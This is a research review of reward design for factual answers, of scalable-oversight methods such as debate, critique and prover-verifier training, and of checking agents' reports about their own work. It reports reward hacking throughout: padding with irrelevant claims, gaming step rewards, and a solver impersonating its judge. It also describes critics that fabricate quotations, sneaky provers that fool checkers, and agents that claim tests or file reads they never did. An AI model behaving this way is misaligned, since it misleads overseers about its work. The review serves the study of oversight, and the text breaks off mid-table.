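### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first released their study in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Their reward is meant to discourage brevity and irrelevance as well as false claims:

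reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The table applies the formula to three invented answers. The first contains one correct claim, the second contains 50 claims of which 45 are supported, and the third contains 50 correct claims about the wrong subject. The table assumes that the judge prefers only the second answer to the reference.

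| | One claim | 45 of 50 supported | 50 of 50, off the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/(T + 1) | 0.500 | 0.882 | 0.980 |
| log(1 + F) | 0.69 | 3.83 | 3.93 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward with λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0.500 | 0.882 | 0.980 |
| Reward with λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Reward with λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 0.569 | 1.365 | 1.374 |

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also halves the reward for the one-claim answer. This term favors longer answers even when λ is 0, as Amatya and colleagues point out. At 90% precision, an answer with ten claims earns 0.82 and one with fifty earns 0.88.

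A μ of 0.1 makes relevance worth about ten points of precision, just enough here for the useful answer to score higher. With the larger λ, the irrelevant answer scores higher again because its five extra supported claims count twice. The relevance term reduces the reward for straying from the question but doesn't rule out straying.

### Removing one term at a time

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 7,000 questions written by another model. Llama first learned to imitate its own most precise answers, then learned from the reward. The researchers then varied the reward's weights. The table gives averages over six collections of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

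| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

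Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. They did not contain fewer facts, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator. Adding the reward for detail improved both precision and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. A developer who looked only at precision and detail would have picked this model, even though it had the lowest win rate.

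Adding the relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate above 50%. Raising λ, the weight on the detail term, to 0.1 produced the most supported claims but brought the win rate back below 50%, to 45.7%. The researchers set λ to 0 for their main model, so their headline results come from a reward without the detail term.

### Six benchmarks and a second checker

The main model improved on the original in precision on every collection.

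| Questions | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

Precision rose most on Factory-Hard, which was also the only collection where the win rate fell below 50%. Direct preference optimization takes less compute and trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers instead of scoring new ones. It reached almost the same average precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

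During training, Chen and colleagues used a faster version of VeriScore, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and labeled the claims. It took under five seconds per answer instead of about two minutes. For the results in the table, they used the original VeriScore, which uses different models for both steps, so the gains don't depend on peculiarities of the 70B model's labels.

But both versions look for support in Google results, so they are likely to accept a false claim if a convincing web page supports it. Neither assesses whether a claim is worth making. Switching from a small judge in training to GPT-4o in the evaluation has a similar limit, because model judges share many preferences. No person checked any of the answers, which the researchers attributed to an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

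Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with a tenth of the training, and they trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, rather than the whole model. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact, and the number of supported claims fell. The reward hardly changed in this run, so the result is weak evidence about the full method. When they compared all five methods on one model and one set of tests, none was substantially better than the untrained model.

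They also found irrelevant true claims in 36% of the biographies from their version of Chen and colleagues' method, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. However, the other methods that produced long answers yielded about as many. This is good evidence that the reward does not penalize filler, but not that the reward caused the filler.

### Scoring each step

A single score for a long answer doesn't identify which sentence was wrong. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) score every sentence of a model's reasoning against passages supplied with the question. A sentence gets 1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. For example, if the passages imply two of four sentences, contradict one and do neither for the last, the average is 0.25, and a correct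 final answer brings the total to 1.25.

The procedure then adjusts each sentence separately. If that answer scored above the average of the model's attempts at the same question, training makes its sentences more probable, except for the contradicted one, which becomes less probable. Training therefore no longer reinforces a false step when the final answer happens to be correct.

The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, but there the model only picks the correct one of two answers, so guessing would give 50%. None of these tests measures how the method affects long biographies. The method also needs trustworthy passages for every training question.

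Rewards averaged over steps are also easy to manipulate. *FAPO* (2025) rewarded the share of correct steps in mathematical reasoning, and the model learned to write only the steps in which it had high confidence and skip the rest. Performance improved early on and then stalled. *ScalePRM* reports models that split simple operations into many trivial, correct steps. Under a different formula, a model put its whole solution into one step, because a single correct step earned a perfect score.

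### Rewarding what the model already knows

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the model's own knowledge as the standard. Before training, the Baidu team has the model answer each question eight times, extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The team removes duplicates and unimportant claims from the supported ones and uses the rest as a checklist for that question. It also trains a small program on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true.

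During training, an answer earns reward for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and making claims that the small program rates as likely to be true. Smaller reward terms cover general quality, format and length. Scoring is fast because none of this requires a search.

The researchers varied the weights on Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall in the table were measured on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, where 32 supported claims count as full recall. Win rates are against the original model on LongFact.

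| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

When rewarded for truthfulness alone, the model made far fewer false claims by leaving out much of what it knew. Adding the checklist restored the coverage because the model was now penalized for each omitted item. The very high win rates over the original model are less impressive than they look, since the original was a base model that had never been trained to hold a conversation.

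The approach can't teach a model anything new. The checklist omits any fact that appears in none of the eight attempts, and it could list an error as a fact if the model and Wikipedia share it. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between honesty and correctness, because the approach aims to have the model express what it has already learned.

### One contradiction and the reward is zero

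*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with no partial credit. A program retrieves passages from web pages saved for each question, and a model judge compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if the judge finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

This makes padding useless, because an answer earns nothing once the judge finds a false claim, however many true facts surround it.

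The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Hallucination rates are the share of incorrect claims in long answers and the share of incorrect answers to short questions. The AlpacaEval score is a measure of general usefulness.

| Reward | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
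| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced hallucinations most and barely lowered the AlpacaEval score, while the VeriScore reward lowered it by 12.5 points. In biographies, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward mostly dropped wrong claims, as the total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, the model declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%.

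Counting only contradictions isn't enough to produce this result. When the researchers rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model shifted towards correct but less relevant statements. When they replaced the 0-or-1 reward with a rating out of ten, the model learned the style that the judge scored highly.

A model can earn the all-or-nothing reward with an empty answer, since an empty answer contradicts nothing. The main safeguard is a penalty that grows as the model's word choices depart from those of the original model. In one comparison, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented them. But the main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without losing much usefulness, so developers apparently can't copy the weight from one setting to another. The reward also doesn't penalize an invented detail about an obscure person if none of the retrieved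 pages mentions it.

### Every sentence necessary and correct

Many developers now train on rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question should contain. The usual reward is the weighted share of the list that an answer covers, so it doesn't discourage extra material. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a reward called FORK, which also requires each part of an answer to be necessary and correct.

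1. A program splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. A model judge matches units to rubric items. Each item has one point of credit, which its matching units share equally.
3. The judge sets a threshold, and a unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches it.
4. The judge separately marks each unit as factually correct or not.
5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and recall is the weighted share of the rubric that the answer covers.
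6. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, with an optional weight β that favors recall when it is above 1.

Suppose a rubric requires Einstein's birthplace and the name of his prize. An answer has four sentences: two give his birthplace as Ulm, the third names the prize, and the fourth says that Germany is in Europe. The sentences earn 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0 points. With a threshold of 0.6, only the sentence about the prize counts as necessary, so precision is 25%, recall is 100% and the reward is 0.40. Deleting the repeated birthplace and the remark about Germany raises the reward to 1.

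The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and evaluated it with GPT-5.4, which they had not used in training. The win rate in this table compares the trained model with the untrained one.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
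| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Rewarding coverage made the answers nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the originals only 3.1% of the time. FORK kept most of the added coverage in answers less than half as long. On HealthBench, it won 74.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the coverage reward. The paper's abstract reports smaller gaps because it compares FORK with OnlineRubrics, a stronger baseline than the coverage reward. OnlineRubrics won 10.6% of the time on the first test, compared with 68.0% for FORK, and 22.1% on HealthBench.

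FORK improves win rate modestly over rewarding the judge's overall preference, and it improves coverage and precision more clearly. Its factual check may be its weakest part. Ryu and colleagues describe no search step, so the judge relies only on what it learned in training to rate whether a medical sentence is true. On a small sample, its correctness verdicts had a correlation of 0.70 with the majority verdict of three leading models, which could itself be wrong.

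### What the defences catch

Developers have several defences against these failures, and each catches different ones.

| Defence | Brevity | Vague or irrelevant claims | Checker's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for detail | Yes | No, and may encourage them | No |
| Reward for relevance or necessity | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Withheld checker with the same criteria | No | No | Those it doesn't share |
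| Withheld judge of the whole answer | Mostly | Mostly | Only those it notices |
| Fresh human audit of sampled claims | No | If auditors also mark relevance | Yes, if auditors have time |
| Early stopping | If another measure reveals it | If another measure reveals them | If another measure reveals them |

Adding objectives works best when a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean of precision and recall with a plain average, precision was 2 points higher and recall 6 points lower, because the model could trade one for the other. Chen and colleagues' reward is also a sum, which is why the irrelevant answer in the worked example could score nearly as high as the useful one.

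A withheld checker plays no part in training, so the model can't adapt to its errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the checker used in training with a separate panel of judges. One training checker agreed with the panel on 76–82% of verdicts and another on 92%. The better checker reduced the model's exploitation of checker errors but didn't end it, since the panel still rejected some of the items that checker newly credited.

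A withheld checker's task matters as much as its independence. GPT-5.4, a withheld checker for the model trained on rubric coverage, confirmed that coverage had risen from 22.6% to 35.7%, but when it compared whole answers, it almost always chose the ones from before training. A checker also stops being fully withheld once a developer tries many rewards and keeps the one that does best on that checker.

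Human audits have to be repeated because a checker's error rates can change as the model trains. At $4 per answer, labeling the roughly 16,000 answers in Chen and colleagues' main training run would cost about $64,000, but auditing 250 from the finished model would cost $1,000. People can notice problems that the scores weren't designed to measure. Amatya and colleagues' two annotators both judged that 24 of the 300 items they received as claims weren't claims. But the two agreed on only 78% of labels, so a small audit can miss a modest change in error rates. An auditor who sees only isolated claims also can't tell what the answer left out.

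Early stopping limits the damage when a model improves first and learns to exploit the checker later. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model trained with the weaker checker reached its highest score on HealthBench, an outside test, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger checker, the score was still rising at the end of training. A developer would have had to watch the outside test to stop at the peak, because the training reward doesn't show when real improvement ends.

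Chen, Asai and colleagues also used a stopping rule with the all-or-nothing reward, ending training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. They used the same tests to show that general ability survived, which makes that finding somewhat less surprising. The VeriScore model lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, so either the rule didn't apply to that run or it stopped training too late.

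Stopping training early doesn't fix a reward that makes the model worse from the start. Under the rubric-coverage reward, precision and the win rate fell throughout training, so stopping earlier would only have produced a less damaged model. A developer can look for such faults before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* did this by testing each checker on generated examples with known scores. For factual answers, the examples could include a one-line biography, a page of immigration law in reply to a question about Leon Wildes, and a claim that cites one of the fake studies of bixonimania.

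## Checking claims the evaluator cannot verify alone

An audit of a model's claims works only if the auditors can find out which ones are true. Someone with an hour to check a model's summary of a 200-page report can't do that, and neither can someone who doesn't understand the mathematics in an answer. These evaluators have no answer key and know less than the model. People whom Wen and colleagues put in a similar position approved many wrong answers. Researchers have therefore tried using other models to help the evaluator. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. In critique, a model points out possible errors in an answer. In prover-verifier training, a model learns to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow.

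### Testing with hidden answers

To learn whether such help works, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. They pick a judge weaker than the models assisting it, or they withhold something from the judge, such as the text a question is about. Then they measure how often the judge is right alone and with help. If they withheld a text, they can also measure how well the judge does after reading it, which gives

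gap recovered = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy alone)

A judge who gets 50% right alone, 70% with help and 90% with the text has recovered half the gap.

Researchers have to check that the hidden answers are right. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about a 2026 experiment, reports that machine-generated labels in existing datasets were often wrong. The team dropped three collections of programming and mathematics problems for this reason.

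### Debate over a hidden story

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. They hoped that a debater would find it harder to defend a lie than to refute one. The best-known test is by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. It used questions from QuALITY about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one:

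1. Two copies of a model read the story, about 7,000 tokens long. The judge sees only the question and the two answers.
2. The researchers assign each copy an answer, and both write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies, for three rounds in all.
4. A program compares every quotation with the story and marks it as verified if the words match exactly.
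5. The judge reads the arguments and picks an answer.

The baseline was consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks it questions. Human judges were right 60% of the time alone, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. GPT-4-Turbo as the judge was right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. It scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate recovered about 60% of the gap.

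Khan and colleagues also had the models write several versions of each argument and keep the most persuasive. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Optimizing for the judge's approval therefore improved the judge's accuracy when an opponent was present, the opposite of what happened to Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

The consultancy figure for GPT-4-Turbo may be too low. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael said the model judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that always believed the consultant would score 50%, however good the arguments were. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and others repeated the test with a calibrated judge and with debaters trained against copies of themselves. Stronger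 debaters again made the judge more accurate.

### What a verified quotation adds

Suppose two debaters dispute whether a drug prevents strokes, and the evidence is a 200-page trial report that the judge has no time to read. The report is invented and contains these sentences:

- Page 12: "Among patients under 60, the drug halved the number of strokes."
- Page 88: "Across all patients, we found no evidence that the drug prevented strokes."
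- Page 143: "One hospital put its patients in the wrong groups, and the result on page 88 includes them."

The debater defending the drug could falsely quote the report as finding "half as many strokes across all patients". A program that searches the report for those words won't find them, so the judge knows not to trust the quotation.

The debater can instead quote page 12 accurately, though that page covers only younger patients. Or it can quote four words from page 88, "the drug prevented strokes", and the program will verify them because the report contains those words in that order. Showing the judge the whole sentence around each quotation would expose the second trick but not the first. The opponent has to find page 88 and quote it to expose the first. A lone consultant arguing for the drug has an incentive to leave page 88 out, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026)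 notes that many judging errors in an earlier study of human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

If neither debater mentions page 143, the judge will reject the claim based on a result that may be wrong. Every quotation is real, and nothing in the debate suggests that a page was left out. A verified quotation, like a citation, can also come from a document that is wrong.

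Khan and colleagues found that the model judge did worst when it saw arguments without quotations, better when it saw both, and best when it saw only quotations. The debaters' own prose therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. But model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. When human judges picked the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

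Some evidence, such as an image, is hard to quote. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) used a judge that couldn't see the image under discussion, and warns that an eloquent model can lead such a judge to a false conclusion by inventing descriptions.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

In these experiments, the debaters gave the judge pieces of a story it had never seen, and much of the benefit may therefore have come from receiving that evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks, and in six of them no information was hidden from the judge. The tasks included science, mathematics and the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength judged.

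Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout. When a text was hidden from them, all but the weakest judge were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone, though every judge was most accurate when it could read the text. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, debate made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself.

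Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges were about as likely to side with a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as with one that had chosen the right answer. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

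Two larger studies had people judge factual claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19, who judged claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The models could cite reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used lesser-known topics in science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life", and assigned 507 people to debate, consultancy or group variants. The table shows how often judges were right with and without help.

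| Study | Judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% → 76% | 48% → 54% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49% of people who started with the right answer still had it after a consultant argued for the wrong one.

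The 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues found for people is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below coin-toss accuracy, so it had more room to improve. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in their final accuracy could be due to chance.

Debate had mixed results with model judges, the kind developers would mostly use. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

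### Critiques that a person confirms

In a critique, one model writes an answer, another points out possible errors, and a person or a model judge checks them and decides whether to accept the answer. Critiques are useful if confirming an error is easier than finding one. For example, a programmer may overlook a bug that appears only when a list is empty, but can run the program on an empty list once somebody suggests it.

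In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critic models at OpenAI with RLHF. On code with naturally occurring model errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also found errors in hundreds of items of ChatGPT's training data that human raters had marked "flawless".

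The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The 63% figure measures preference, so it doesn't show how often a critique led to the right verdict.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) directly measured how accurate a judge's verdicts were. A strong model solved programming or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five model pairs, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions, which lowered its false positive rate by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

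The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs where the method failed, the judges checked much less after receiving a critique and tended to summarize it instead. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only five pairs. A developer can test for it beforehand by measuring both models on problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing, so the method needs less compute.

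### Training with a critic

A critic that is useful with a finished model might stop being useful during training, because training rewards whatever convinces the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model as the judge instead of people.) The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge saw only the solution in one version and also saw a critique in the other, where the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's.

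Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. The lack of a decline matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

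The critic also learned bad habits. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Even then, it quibbled over ambiguous wording in the problems and rarely conceded that a solution was right, although it had been instructed to. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Further rounds had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' study, but those models hadn't been trained to win, so their critics may have had less practice at misleading the judge.

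Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a critic made the solver more accurate but also taught the critic to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They think this is probably the default outcome unless developers restrict the players. They add that persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones outside mathematics.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

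A developer can also make the answer itself easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the "helpful" prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.
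4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the cycle repeats.

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds of training, and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only a small model had checked solutions during training. But they got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, because training against the verifier had also made that prover better at deceiving people. A developer therefore has to be sure which prover is answering.

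The training requires problems with known answers, since the provers' rewards depend on whether a solution is correct. The developer can only hope that the clear style carries over to problems without an answer key. Clearer writing also does little to help a reader check a bare fact such as "Einstein was born in Ulm", which, unlike a calculation, has no steps to follow.

### Is a true claim easier to defend?

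Debate relies on the truth having an advantage in an argument. In a tournament among 20 debaters, Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and that this advantage grew with their overall skill. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the right answer, but on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, it didn't clearly grow with skill.

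Some of the advantage may come from RLHF, which developers had used to train these models to be honest. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model trained to win could lose that reluctance. When the researchers selected consultants for persuasiveness, those arguing for wrong answers benefited more than those arguing for right ones.

Recognizing a correct answer is also different from being able to convince a judge of it. In an additional experiment in 2026, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The same model could soon tell right solutions from wrong ones when it acted as the judge, but it learned to convince the actual judge only slowly.

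In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, discussion among judges seemed to favor false answers. Groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. A judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The pattern was reversed in groups of different models. The researchers had instructed some of the judges to start from a false belief, which may have made those judges less likely to change their answers.

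If the available evidence doesn't settle a question, a judge who has to choose will pick the better speaker. Setting aside verdicts the judge isn't sure of helps. In Khan and colleagues' ordinary debates, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In Carro and colleagues' study, 28% of verdicts had at least 85% confidence, and just 75% of those were right.

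Debate also fails if both models share an error. If a model learned from the fake studies that bixonimania is real, a copy assigned to argue the opposite may offer only general doubts. A critic that learned the same thing would approve the answer. Using a different model as the opponent helps only if that model did not learn the same error.

Finally, a debater's skill can outgrow the judge's. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warns that on some questions, both debaters' best arguments may be too complex for the judge to follow, which leads to a stalemate. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. A more capable judge can offset some of this gap. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the judge's performance in debates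 on TruthfulQA rose with its general ability.

### Answers that contradict each other

A logical consistency check requires no opponent and almost no knowledge of the subject. The evaluator asks a model several related questions and looks for answers that can't all be true. Suppose a model says that Einstein was born in 1879, moved to the United States in 1933, and was 50 when he moved. At least one of these claims must be false, because somebody born in 1879 turned 54 in 1933. An evaluator who has never heard of Einstein can work that out, but can't tell from the arithmetic which claim is wrong.

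The confidence measures based on agreement ask the same question repeatedly, so they would miss this error if the model gave the same three answers every time. The evaluator can find the contradiction only by comparing answers to different questions.

Contradictions also set a minimum error rate. If an evaluator collects 100 separate sets of three claims and finds a contradiction in 12 of the sets, at least 12 of the 300 claims, or 4%, are false. The true rate could be far higher, since false claims can be consistent with each other.

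For the same reason, consistency is a risky training reward. The model could make its account of Einstein consistent by changing his age to 54, which is right, or his year of birth to 1883, which is wrong, and either change would earn the reward. Contradictions are more useful for helping an evaluator decide what to look up. Here, a reliable source for Einstein's date of birth would rule out 1883.

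## Checking what a model says about its own work

Evaluators need a reliable source to settle a contradiction, and they often have one when a model makes a claim about its own work. Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools that open files, run programs or search the web. The software around the agent usually logs every use of a tool and its result. An evaluator can check factual claims such as "I ran the tests" or "I read the source" by comparing them with the log, inspecting the files or repeating the step, often without knowing much about the subject.

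### From a sentence to a label

The check has four steps:

1. The checker picks out each claim about an action or its result. "I ran the tests and they pass" contains two claims, because tests can pass without the agent having run them.
2. The checker looks in the log for the matching record, which has to concern the same file, the same version of it and the same conditions.
3. Where possible, the checker repeats the step, for example by running the tests again or redoing a calculation.
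4. The checker labels the claim confirmed if the evidence bears it out, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and unrecorded if the evidence can't settle it.

The second step is easy to get wrong, because a genuine record may concern something other than the work being reported. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submitted a fix for a live service and reported the service "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was of the previous version, and the new one hadn't started. In a case from *AgentSWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both practice cases, although the finished file differed from every version the model had run.

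Repeating a step can't always verify an agent's report. A test that passes today doesn't show that the agent ran it yesterday, and nobody should repeat a payment or a deletion just to check a report. If the agent says it read a source, the log can confirm that it opened the page, but the checker still has to see whether the page supports the claim the agent cites it for.

### One report, five claims

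Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a billing program that gets some totals wrong, and the agent ends with this report:

> I read all 12 files in the billing folder and corrected the rounding error. I ran all 48 tests on the final version, and they pass. I also worked through one invoice by hand.

| Claim | Log | Repeating the step | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It read all 12 files | It opened nine | Not possible | Contradicted |
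| It corrected the rounding error | It edited the rounding code | The totals are now right | Confirmed |
| It ran all 48 tests on the final version | It ran 14 tests, then edited the code again | Not possible | Contradicted |
| All 48 tests pass | No record | All 48 pass | Confirmed |
| It worked through an invoice by hand | No record | Not possible | Unrecorded |

The program works, so an evaluator who only ran the tests would give the agent full marks. But the developer now wrongly believes that three files were reviewed, when nobody opened them.

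The fifth claim is unrecorded rather than contradicted because a model can do a sum in its reasoning without using a tool. A missing record contradicts "I opened the file" only if every way of opening a file leaves a record. Otherwise, that claim is also unrecorded.

### How often agents misreport their work

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so, and defended the claim when challenged. Today's agents have such tools but still report work they haven't done.

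*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. All the files fitted within each model's input limit, so the task was feasible. A program checked the logs and counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file, whether through a direct read, a search or a helper agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A model judge then compared each report with the list of untouched files. The table gives shares of all runs.

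| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
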